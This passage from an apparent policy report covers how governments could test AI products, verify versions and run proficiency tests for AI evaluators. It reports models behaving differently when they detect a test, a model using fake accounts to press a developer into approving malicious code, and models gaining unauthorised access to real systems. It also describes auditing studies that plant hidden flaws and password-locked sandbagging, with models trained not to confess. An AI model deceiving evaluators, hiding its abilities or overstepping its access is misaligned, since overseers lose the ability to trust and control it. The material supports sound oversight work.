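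Evaluators get the closest access by working inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outside evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees. They can check whether a company keeps its safety promises, which they could not learn through any interface. But they are badly placed to judge whether a translated science chapter would mislead a twelve-year-old in Akureyri.

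| Form of access | Fitness for local use | Compliance with law | Dangerous capabilities | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Only if the tester can rebuild the rest of the product | The model's behaviour, but not the supplier's handling of data | Strong, including tests without safeguards | A fixed copy for comparison |
| Public interface | Strong | The product's behaviour only | Weak, because safeguards can mask what the model can do | Good for repeated tests, but without logs |
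| Privileged interface | Strong if the settings match the product's | Strong if it includes logs and documents | Strong | Strong if it continues after the sale and includes notice of changes |
| Presence inside the developer | Little use | The developer's internal records and procedures | Strongest, since it includes models still in training | Covers the developer's own monitoring, but little of local use |

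### Matching the tested version to the version in use

A laboratory labels each tube, because a correct result is useless if it belongs to another patient. Downloaded weights can be labelled even more reliably with a hash, a short string calculated from the whole file. Any change to the weights will almost certainly produce a different hash, so two institutes that get the same one can be confident that they hold the same model. A tester can't calculate a hash for a model that stays on the supplier's computers. The tester can record the date, the settings and the version name that the service displays, but has to trust the supplier that the name still refers to the same model.

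The label also has to cover the rest of the system. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that a finding hold only within a stated boundary. The description of that boundary would list the version, connected tools, permitted uses, users, data and human oversight, along with whatever the testers left out, so a finding about a tool in Dublin schools would not automatically hold in Reykjavík. If a pool applied this rule strictly, its members could seldom reuse one another's results. But members using the same version and settings could reasonably share findings on errors that don't depend on the country, such as wrong arithmetic. They would then retest whatever depends on the local language.

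Sometimes testers change the version on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that come with released models as standard. The result indicates what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards, but not how often the released product would help an attacker, so the report needs to state which the testers measured.

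If a supplier doesn't announce its updates, testers can still look for changes by running the same questions again.

Suppose the Icelandic ministry finds that a system translates 180 of 200 passages acceptably in August and 168 in November. If the passages were new each time, the fall from 90% to 84% could easily be chance. If they were the same, the ministry can compare the translations one by one. Some will get better and others worse even without an update, because the system's answers vary. If 8 got better and 20 got worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The ministry should then run the test again and ask the supplier what changed. It shouldn't accuse the supplier on this evidence alone, since anyone who tests every month will eventually see a split this uneven by chance.

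Lawmakers who specify when assessments must be repeated have mostly set fixed intervals. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress that would require an assessment every six months. Both concern how developers manage catastrophic risks. Even six months is a long time between assessments of a product that may change within a week.

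A product's test result should expire when the version, settings or use changes. It should also expire after a fixed period, so that retesting can catch unannounced changes. A ministry might repeat the full textbook test before each school year and run a short fixed test every month. If the supplier refuses to give notice of updates, the short test becomes the main protection and should probably be run more often.

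### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Test tasks often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented companies or an overly convenient temptation. In 2025, testers were already recording outputs in which models described a task as looking like a test. If a model behaves more cautiously when it identifies a task as a test, it will do better in the test than in use.

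In one test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether the newer models had better training or had detected the test. The difference matters to a buyer, because better training should also help in ordinary use, whereas good behaviour that depends on detecting a test may disappear outside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

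A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In four other cases that Anthropic disclosed, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that believes it is being tested may act more recklessly than it would in use, so testers can't assume that every result is too favourable.

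The textbook test is less exposed to this problem because real chapters sent through a teacher's account look like a teacher's work. Tests of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests are more exposed, but testers can make them less obvious by adapting requests from real users. Testers should also compare the results with a sample of real use after the launch.

### Who can compel access

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models. It can demand information about a model and access to evaluate it, and can require the developer to reduce risks. Ultimately, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

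Malta cannot use these powers itself, but it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The powers apply to developers of very capable models, so they don't help much with an essay-marking tool from a small Valletta company. They are most useful to a small state when it suspects a fault in a model that many products share.

American states have moved faster to recognise evaluators than to require developers to admit them. The Illinois law does require large developers to undergo outside audits. A California law passed in September 2026 will have the state designate independent verification organisations, but according to Kalkar and colleagues it does not require any company to use one. Under a pilot, Connecticut can choose up to five such organisations to assess AI systems against its standards.

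A small country outside the EU could pass a law like Illinois's, but a developer might then decide that a market of 400,000 people is not worth the trouble and stop selling there. A small government will therefore usually have to bargain for access.

### Bargaining for access

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. Iceland's ministry could ask for a test account with the same settings as the schools' accounts, notice before any change to the model or its hidden instructions, and a few weeks when both the old and new versions are available. It could also ask for the right to publish results, share them with a pool, and leave the contract if the system fails a retest. A reseller can promise only what the model's developer allows, so the ministry should ask what the developer has agreed to. If the supplier refuses these terms, the ministry at least learns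 before paying that it can't check the product properly.

Several governments can jointly ask a supplier for the same conditions. The supplier then negotiates one set of terms instead of a separate set for each government, and stands to lose more sales if it refuses. The members must decide beforehand which conditions they would give up, or the supplier can offer each of them a separate discount.

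Even the EU does not assume that it will have access. In its action plan on cybersecurity, the European Commission complains that developers, often outside Europe, decide without clear criteria who may use AI with advanced cyber capabilities. It planned to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026 on how developers can give European organisations access, including what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws it. The blueprint will place no new duties on developers. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. These measures are for organisations that want to use the models for cyber defence, but a testing pool could take the same approach.

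Open-weight models give a small government the most control. If a ministry runs one on its own computers, or pays a contractor to do so, nobody else can change it, so test results stay valid until the ministry changes the system. But the ministry has to fix security problems itself, and the model's faults remain until the ministry updates or replaces it. An open-weight model may also perform worse than the best commercial product. The Irish leaderboard, which had an open-weight model in its top five, suggests that the gap may be modest in some small languages.

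### The AEF-1 conditions and the promises of September 2026

A pool can use AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations by outsiders, as a checklist for these negotiations. In Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need at least the freedom to put any question to the system, and ideally access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results, and be open about their methods.

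Evaluators need time as well as access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers who gave them very little time. A week may be enough to run an existing English test, but not to write tasks in Icelandic and find teachers to mark the answers. AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access, as Adan and colleagues point out, so it can help a pool judge an offer of access but not obtain one.

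In September 2026 the largest developers began to promise much more access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules and would report incidents. OpenAI made a similar commitment that month, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but by mid-October it had published no plan to carry it out.

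Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. In October, Anthropic admitted a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

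Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is a fair objection to the comparison, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR can still publish what it finds while it has access, so the practical value of that access depends heavily on the publication rules.

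Those rules soon became the main point of dispute. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the terms for METR, under which Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require certain kinds of information to be removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some details could help malicious users, while others, such as those about training, are commercially sensitive. Kalkar and colleagues see the tension over publication as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

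Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are too immature for outsiders to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence. Published evidence would let rival companies learn from one another and let scientists outside the industry join the debate. It would also let readers judge the evaluators. This is the most important benefit for a small government, because an official who sees only a verdict cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from one who was too friendly with the company.

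Cotra accepts that some cuts are unavoidable. After investigating an attack by an OpenAI model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, METR itself published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

### What the members of a pool would see

METR's October review shows how much a public report can leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's August report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's claim that models acting against their developer's intentions were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

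This was partly because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official in Reykjavík who had read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review but removed nothing, so the public learned what the reviewers concluded, though not all the evidence behind it.

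This review was fairly light and was done under older terms, without the employee-like access. In November, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

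The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed on an important estimate. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, which a reader might have taken to mean 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

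Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a joint assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A pool should insist on at least such a statement in every report it relies on.

Most members of a pool would probably receive the redacted version. A developer that shows its secrets to six people in its offices may not want to send them to fifteen governments, some of which must answer freedom-of-information requests. EU membership may not solve this, because outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, and a national authority may need a separate agreement to read them.

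The pool could instead appoint two specialists from different institutions to read the full findings under a duty of secrecy. They would tell the members whether the missing evidence changes the conclusion, and could disagree publicly with the evaluator or with each other. Every member should still receive some facts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. Explaining these should not require a company to reveal a secret.

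The problem is much smaller for tests of local fitness. A pool that tests a textbook translator through an ordinary account produces the evidence itself. Its members can read all of it except pupils' personal data and any questions they want to keep for the next test, unless someone has signed a contract that lets the supplier forbid publication.

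## Proficiency testing, or how to check the testers

Few small governments employ anyone who could find a fault in a scoring program, so a government may be unable to judge a test even if it receives all the evidence behind it. Most doctors are in the same position when they read a blood result, and they rely partly on proficiency testing, which compares laboratories' answers with an assigned value.

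The practice began in American hospitals in the 1940s. The College of American Pathologists' *First CAP Chemistry Survey* describes a 1946 survey, directed by F. William Sunderman, that tested how accurately Pennsylvania laboratories made some common chemical measurements. Sunderman and William Belk published the results the next year, and many were unacceptably far from the correct values. The college then planned a national survey of 100 to 200 laboratories. By 1949 it was posting samples to 650 laboratories, and about 500 sent back results. Laboratories that struggled with the samples had the most reason not to reply, though the other 150 or so may have just been busy.

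### How a round works

Organisers now follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17043. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of the current edition, sets out the steps. The organiser first plans the round and decides how to establish the assigned value. It then makes the items, checks that they are uniform and stable, and sends them out with instructions. Participants test the items and return their results. The organiser scores and reports on the results, and deals with complaints and appeals.

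The check for uniformity protects participants, because a laboratory that correctly measures a vial containing less glucose than the rest will appear to have made a mistake. Stability matters because a sample may spoil in the post. AI models with downloadable weights are easier to handle, since every participant can use the hash to confirm that it has an identical copy. A model on a company's servers makes a poor test item unless the company promises to leave it unchanged until the round ends.

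A laboratory with a bad score has to find the cause and consider whether the same fault affected its patients' results. The causes are often mundane. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001) cites research on toxicology laboratories where staff had misread instrument codes or mishandled the figures on printouts. A similar mistake lowered Singapore's first maths score in the Network's 2024 pilot.

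It is less clear whether the rounds make laboratories better. The National Bureau of Standards, then the US measurement agency, found no meaningful change in accuracy over two years of an early federal programme. Later research reviewed by Peterson and Gaensslen found that laboratories improved steadily in their first three or four years of testing. Two other studies attributed the improvement mainly to training and to poor performers dropping out. Whether poor laboratories improved or left matters little to a government choosing a tester.

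### Scores, and why agreement is not accuracy

Organisers usually convert each numerical result into a z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) / σ

Here x is the participant's result and σ (sigma) is the variation that the organiser considers normal for competent testers. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3, in either direction, is a warning, and 3 or more is a failure. If competent testers' results vary as much as the organiser assumes, about one in 20 of their scores will fall outside ±2 by chance, and about three in 1,000 will fall outside ±3.

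The score depends heavily on the source of the assigned value. Suppose eight testing bodies evaluate one fixed model and report how often it gives unsafe answers. The organiser sets σ at 1.5 percentage points. It has no independent measure of the true rate, so it uses the median of the eight results, 12.3%, as the assigned value.

| Body | Unsafe answers reported | z if the assigned value is the median, 12.3% | z if the assigned value is the true rate, 17.5% |
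|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.5% | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| B | 11.8% | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| C | 12.1% | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| D | 12.2% | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| E | 12.4% | 0.1 | −3.4 |
| F | 12.6% | 0.2 | −3.3 |
| G | 13.0% | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| H | 19.0% | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Body H fails badly when scored against the median. But suppose the organiser trained the model to give unsafe answers on certain subjects, measured how often it did so, and so knows the true rate is 17.5%. Scored against that rate, H passes and the other seven fail.

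This could easily happen with AI. If seven bodies used a judge model as lenient as the one in the Network's language exercise, and H used human judges, the seven would get similar but wrong results. An organiser that relied on the median would then tell H, the only accurate tester, to correct its methods.

Agreement among laboratories is often a good guide in chemistry. Peterson and Gaensslen cite several studies in which the average of all participants' results came very close to the true value. But a large chemistry survey may include hundreds of laboratories using several methods, whose errors partly cancel out. Eight AI institutes that share software and judge models have much less protection against making the same error.

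Even chemists sometimes have to judge a laboratory by whether its results agree with those of other laboratories, rather than by whether they are correct. Organisers may process blood so that it survives the post, and a method that works on fresh blood can give wrong results on the processed material. The College of American Pathologists gives the example of a laboratory whose instrument is off by 15 milligrams per decilitre. From the test result alone, nobody can tell how much of the difference from the correct value comes from the instrument and how much from the material. Organisers therefore usually compare each laboratory only with others using the same method. This shows whether a laboratory uses the method properly, but it can miss an error that affects everyone who uses it.

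The college therefore also runs accuracy-based surveys. The professional body ADLM contrasts these with traditional surveys, designed mainly to make results comparable between laboratories. Organisers who take the assigned value from the participants can compare it with an independent reference value, a useful compromise included in a guide published by GSO, the standards organisation of the Gulf states. An AI organiser could do the same by having native speakers mark a sample of the answers before it declares one body wrong and seven right.

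### The American pass rule

In the United States, a 1988 federal law known as CLIA requires clinical laboratories to take part in proficiency testing for many common tests. States can run their own schemes if they are strict enough. New York, for example, requires its laboratories to use the state's programme, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*.

For most tests on the list, a laboratory receives five samples in each of three rounds a year. It passes a round if it gets at least four of the five right. A few tests, such as those for blood groups, require a perfect score because a mistake in a transfusion can kill. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to stop offering the test.

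Five samples are too few to identify a poor laboratory reliably. Suppose a laboratory gets 30% of its results wrong, which would be dangerous for patients. Its probability of getting all five right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and its probability of getting exactly four right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 36%. Since four correct results are enough to pass, it passes a round about 53% of the time. Over a year of three rounds, it has about a 54% chance of avoiding a second failure.

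Under this rule, a good laboratory that gets 2% of its results wrong fails less than one round in 200. The rule is a reasonable choice because a regulator that can close a service needs to avoid false accusations, but a pass is weak evidence that a laboratory is good. With 20 samples and the same 80% pass mark, the bad laboratory would pass about 24% of the time, and with 50 samples about 8%.

An organiser can send an AI tester 200 saved answers in one file, without the cost of making, packing and posting blood samples. If a panel of native speakers has already established that 40 of the answers are unsafe, the organiser could fail any testing body that misses more than four of them. A body that typically misses 5% of unsafe answers would pass about 95% of the time, and one that typically misses 20% would pass about 8% of the time. The organiser would also need to limit false alarms, because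 a body that marked every answer as unsafe would otherwise pass.

### How laboratories perform when they don't know it is a test

These calculations assume that a laboratory treats a test sample like any other. In an open test, the staff know which sample is the test, though not what it contains, so they may take special care with it. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they measure ordinary samples only once. Anecdotally, some laboratories also stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments first.

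In a blind test, the sample arrives disguised as ordinary work. In 1977, LaMotte and colleagues published the clearest early comparison of blind and open testing, based on two trials of laboratories that tested urine for drugs. In 1973 and 1975, the laboratories received a set of open samples, which they knew were tests, while hospital administrators or doctors sent them an identical set as if it came from patients. In every comparison for which there were data, the laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the open samples. Because the same laboratories tested the same material at the same time, the difference is hard to explain except by how they treated the samples.

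Hansen, Caudill and Boone (JAMA, 1985) followed 13 laboratories for much longer, sending each one 100 blind samples a year between 1973 and 1981. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples containing barbiturates and from 0% to 100% on those containing cocaine. Peterson and Gaensslen report that the laboratories did consistently worse on the blind samples than in the CDC's open tests, mostly because they missed drugs that were present, and that they did not improve significantly over the years. This comparison is looser than LaMotte's because the open results came only from 1979 to 1981.

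Meanwhile, the open tests suggested there was little to worry about. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that 465 laboratories had averaged 94.9% in the latest quarterly survey, although only about half the country's drug-testing laboratories had joined either of the two main schemes. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, then gave open and blind tests to 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. The laboratories were again less accurate on the blind tests.

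Carelessness may be only part of the explanation. If a doctor didn't say which drug to look for, a laboratory might have used a cheaper, less sensitive method than it would choose for an official test. The effect on the patient is the same, but the laboratory could correct this problem by changing its standard method, without retraining anyone.

The gap between open and blind results is also much smaller in some fields. Peterson and Gaensslen describe a US Army HIV testing programme in which laboratories got 100% of open samples right and 99.6% of blind ones, with four errors in 1,098. In a scheme for drug tests, accuracy was 99.2% in an open round in 1987 and 97% in a blind round in 1989. Among 22 laboratories that measured lead in blood, most did about equally well both ways, but six scored above 80% on open samples and below 80% on blind ones. If laboratories had needed 80% to stay in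 business, open testing would have let all six continue.

Blind tests can also find mistakes made before and after the measurement. When one hospital laboratory resubmitted old control material as patients' samples, its measurements were about as good as in open tests, but the exercise revealed lost reports, mislabelled specimens and tests that nobody had carried out. In AI testing, the equivalent mistakes would include testing the wrong version or using a settings file left over from the previous job. An organiser that sends every participant a clean file with clear instructions will rarely discover these.

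### Laboratories that send their test samples elsewhere

A laboratory can defeat a good open test by asking someone else for the answer. Peterson and Gaensslen cite a study that found clear signs of collusion among small laboratories in doctors' surgeries in one area. American rules forbid a laboratory to discuss its results with others before the deadline, or to send a test sample to another laboratory even if it would normally refer such a sample from a patient.

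The federal government can revoke the certificate of a laboratory that deliberately sends a proficiency testing sample to another laboratory. Revocation closes the laboratory for at least a year, and the government can also bar its owner and operator from running any other. The law at first required revocation in every such case, which could ruin a hospital whose staff had ordered a second test elsewhere as a matter of routine. Congress gave officials more discretion in 2012. Since 2014, they have reserved the heaviest penalty for repeat offenders and for laboratories that report another laboratory's results as their own. A laboratory that reports its own result but saw another laboratory's before the deadline faces a shorter suspension or limits on its certificate.

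AI testers could copy from one another more easily than laboratories can, since they can share a result in a message. An organiser could detect copying by giving participants different versions of an item. If half of them receive a model that gives unsafe answers 12% of the time and the other half receive one that does so 18% of the time, a body that copies from a participant in the other half will report the wrong rate for its own model.

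But a strict ban on outside help would cause problems for a pool. If one member normally runs the models and others mark the answers, as in the Network's exercises, the organiser should test them together, and perhaps also test the markers separately. It should forbid help only from bodies that would not take part in a real test.

### Designated laboratories for chemical weapons

A laboratory's designation by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) depends directly on its proficiency test scores. Most of the OPCW's 193 member states have no laboratory that can prove the presence of a nerve agent, so they rely on a few dozen designated laboratories, including some in small countries such as Finland and Singapore.

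The OPCW designates a laboratory for samples such as soil and water only if it is accredited and has earned three As, or two As and a B, in three consecutive proficiency tests. In each test, the laboratory has 15 days to identify the chemicals the organisers have added and to support every identification with data from more than one technique. It fails if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't in the sample, because a false accusation could start an international crisis. A designated laboratory must take part in a test every year. If it fails, it loses its designation, at least temporarily, and the OPCW stops sending it samples from inspections until it requalifies.

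In addition to these tests, the OPCW divides real samples between at least two designated laboratories and includes control samples. If a laboratory reports finding something in a blank control, that error discredits its report before anyone acts on it.

A pool for AI testing could copy nearly all of this, including the automatic loss of status. But suspension is a credible threat only if someone else can do the work. With only two institutes able to test dangerous capabilities, a pool that suspended one would have only one left, so its members would be tempted to overlook a failure. The members should at least have an agreement with a third institute, even if they seldom use it.

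### AI test items with known answers

The hardest part of such a scheme for AI is making items with answers that nobody can reasonably dispute. Organisers have several options, which check different parts of a tester's work.

| Item | Source of the known answer | Work it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answers from a model | A panel of native speakers marks them beforehand and leaves out disputed cases | Scoring by people or judge models | Doesn't check how the tester questions a model |
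| A translated text with planted errors | The organiser inserts the errors | Markers' ability to find mistakes in their own language | Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
| Records of a finished test with a planted software fault | The organiser changes the scoring program | Checking of code and records | Covers only faults that somebody has thought of |
| A model with a hidden flaw | The organiser trains the flaw into the model and measures it | The whole investigation | Costly to make, and may not resemble a natural flaw |

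Iceland could contribute to the second kind with very little equipment. A teacher could take 200 correctly translated passages from a science book and change 20 of them so that they would mislead a pupil. Any institute that offers to assess Icelandic textbooks would then have to flag those 20 and no others. The teacher should model the changes on mistakes from real machine translations, because an invented error, such as a boiling point of 900 degrees, can be easier to notice than a real one, such as a subtly wrong verb.

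Using models with hidden flaws is much more ambitious, but researchers have now published enough of them to show how a scheme might work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring a particular country.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, and were then instructed that they were PRISM-4. Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained the models further not to confess, again in two ways. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of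 implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession make 56 models.

Training alone doesn't provide an assigned value, because a model may not learn what its trainers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tested each model in 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed the intended behaviour more often than the original Llama did. An organiser would have to run the same check in every language used in the round, since a flaw that appears reliably in English might be rare in Icelandic.

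### Results of the auditing trials

Researchers have used such models to find out how well testers perform. In an early trial that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective without being told what the objective was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

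The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic made the task harder by including harmless models. Their paper *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied "sandbagging", in which a model hides how capable it is. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

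The rules for preparing the models resemble an organiser's checks on blood samples. To show that it had the hidden ability, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. A harmless model could score no more than five points below the model the team had made it from.

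After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, largely because the distracting habits looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed but still got three of the five wrong.

These numbers are too small to establish an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues point out. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no correct answers about 19% of the time. The first team also meant to deceive the second, so the models are more like a malicious developer's product than an ordinary one with an accidental fault. Still, the false accusations should worry a small government. If a ministry cancels a contract because an institute has mistaken odd behaviour for deception, it loses a usable product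 and may have to defend itself in court.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested automated investigators on a larger scale. They had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examine each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any was right. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the flawed model to complete, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped less, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

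Stronger investigators would probably do better. But a proficiency test could not allow ten guesses, because a tester that reports nine imaginary faults along with one real one is of little use to a ministry. AuditBench also has no harmless decoys like those Taylor and colleagues used, so it doesn't measure false accusations.

The success rate also depended on how the trainers had implanted the flaw. With the best tool, the agent identified more than 80% of the flaws in models that had learned from documents. It did much worse with models that had learned from sample conversations, and the tool barely helped with those that had the stronger training against confession. This is like the problem with processed blood, since a tester may be good at finding one kind of artificial flaw and poor at finding other flaws, including natural ones. In Taylor and colleagues' most hopeful result, training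 on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities of every sandbagging model, but they similarly worry that abilities behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model hides for other reasons.

A method that is good at finding one flaw may be poor at finding another. Using chat alone, the agent detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it also had the records of an automated auditing program called Petri, the figures were 37 and 41. A round that contained only one of these flaws could therefore rank either method first, depending on the flaw. An organiser should include several flaws and report a separate score for each, so that a ministry worried about a tutor that agrees with every pupil can find the relevant one.

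The published models can't be used as they are, because anyone can look up the answers. But Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and the program that makes the models, so an organiser could use the same method to plant new flaws and keep them secret until the round closes.

### How to hide a test in an AI tester's normal work

Kalkar and colleagues propose regular proficiency testing for AI evaluators under ISO/IEC 17043, with some tests hidden in routine work where feasible. Forensic science is the best guide to the practical difficulties. An outsider can't secretly test a police laboratory just by posting it a bloodstained shirt, because a convincing case also needs a police file, a plausible story and an officer who can take the laboratory's calls.

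Peterson and Gaensslen tried blind testing with DNA laboratories. In their first ten blind cases, one laboratory realised it was being tested. Two cases produced no result, one because of the laboratory's backlog and the other because of a misunderstanding with the police. The researchers also had to make sure laboratories deleted the invented suspects' DNA profiles from their databases. They estimated that a blind test would cost between seven and 50 times as much as an open one, depending mainly on how complicated it was.

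A laboratory can reduce the cost by testing itself. The Houston Forensic Science Center runs a blind programme in six areas of work, from firearms to digital evidence, alongside the open tests it needs for accreditation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff first studied how real evidence arrives in each section, so that the test cases would look genuine. Between September 2015 and July 2018, they mixed 317 blood-alcohol test samples into the normal casework. Because the laboratory marks its own tests, an outside organiser would still have to check some of the results.

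For AI, a member of the pool could act as the customer. Malta's education ministry might order a test of an essay marker that the organiser had built from an open-weight model and deliberately biased against phrases typical of Maltese speakers. The institute would receive an ordinary request from a real ministry, along with an ordinary account. It would have agreed to such tests in advance but would not know when to expect one. The organiser would need to reveal the test before the institute published anything, and should choose a flaw that would do no harm if the model leaked.

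The disguise could fail if the institute searched for the supplier and found a company with no history. A real supplier could lend its name, but it might also warn the institute. The disguise would not work for a dangerous-capability test, because very few companies make the most advanced models and the institutes know them all.

Part of a test is easier to hide than a whole one. An organiser could mix 20 answers with established marks into a pile of 400 that a national team is already marking. The team would see nothing unusual, and the only extra work would be marking 20 more answers. An organiser could also pick finished assessments at random and have a second team score the saved records again, much as national measles laboratories send a share of their samples for retesting. Rescoring wouldn't show whether the first team asked the right questions, but it would catch a scoring fault like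 Singapore's.

### Why there is no standing scheme yet

No organisation runs regular proficiency tests for AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that neither the standards nor the institutions for establishing evaluators' competence exist yet.

The Network's joint exercises come closest to proficiency testing, but they have a different purpose. ISO/IEC distinguishes proficiency testing from trials that evaluate a method, because participants in those trials must already be competent. The Network's exercises had no assigned values, and nobody passed or failed. This was sensible while the institutes were still learning how to test together, and the threat of public failure might have made them less willing to share their records with one another.

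The lack of agreed methods is still an obstacle to proficiency testing in AI. Laboratories can be graded on their measles testing because everyone agrees on what a measles antibody is. AI testing institutes may reasonably disagree about whether a model that completes only part of a fraud has behaved unsafely, so an organiser would first have to write a definition and train the participants to use it. A good score would then show that an institute can apply that definition, which may not be the one a ministry needs.

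The field is also small, with only eight of the Network's members on record as having run models in its exercises. With so few results, an organiser can't rely on a median, and participants could often guess which anonymous score belongs to whom. If a national AI institute failed publicly, its government might withdraw it from the next round. That loss would matter more than in chemistry, where organisers can recruit hundreds of laboratories and let the worst ones drop out.

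Most importantly, no one yet needs a passing score. American laboratories take part because they would otherwise lose permission to test patients, and the OPCW's laboratories do so to keep their designation, but an AI institute can keep evaluating models without taking part. The members of a pool could change this on a small scale by buying tests only from bodies that had passed a recent round in the relevant language and type of test. They could start with the 200 saved answers, which need no access to a company's systems and no special computers, and add models with hidden flaws once several institutes can find those flaws reliably.

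## Accreditation and the recognition of other people's results

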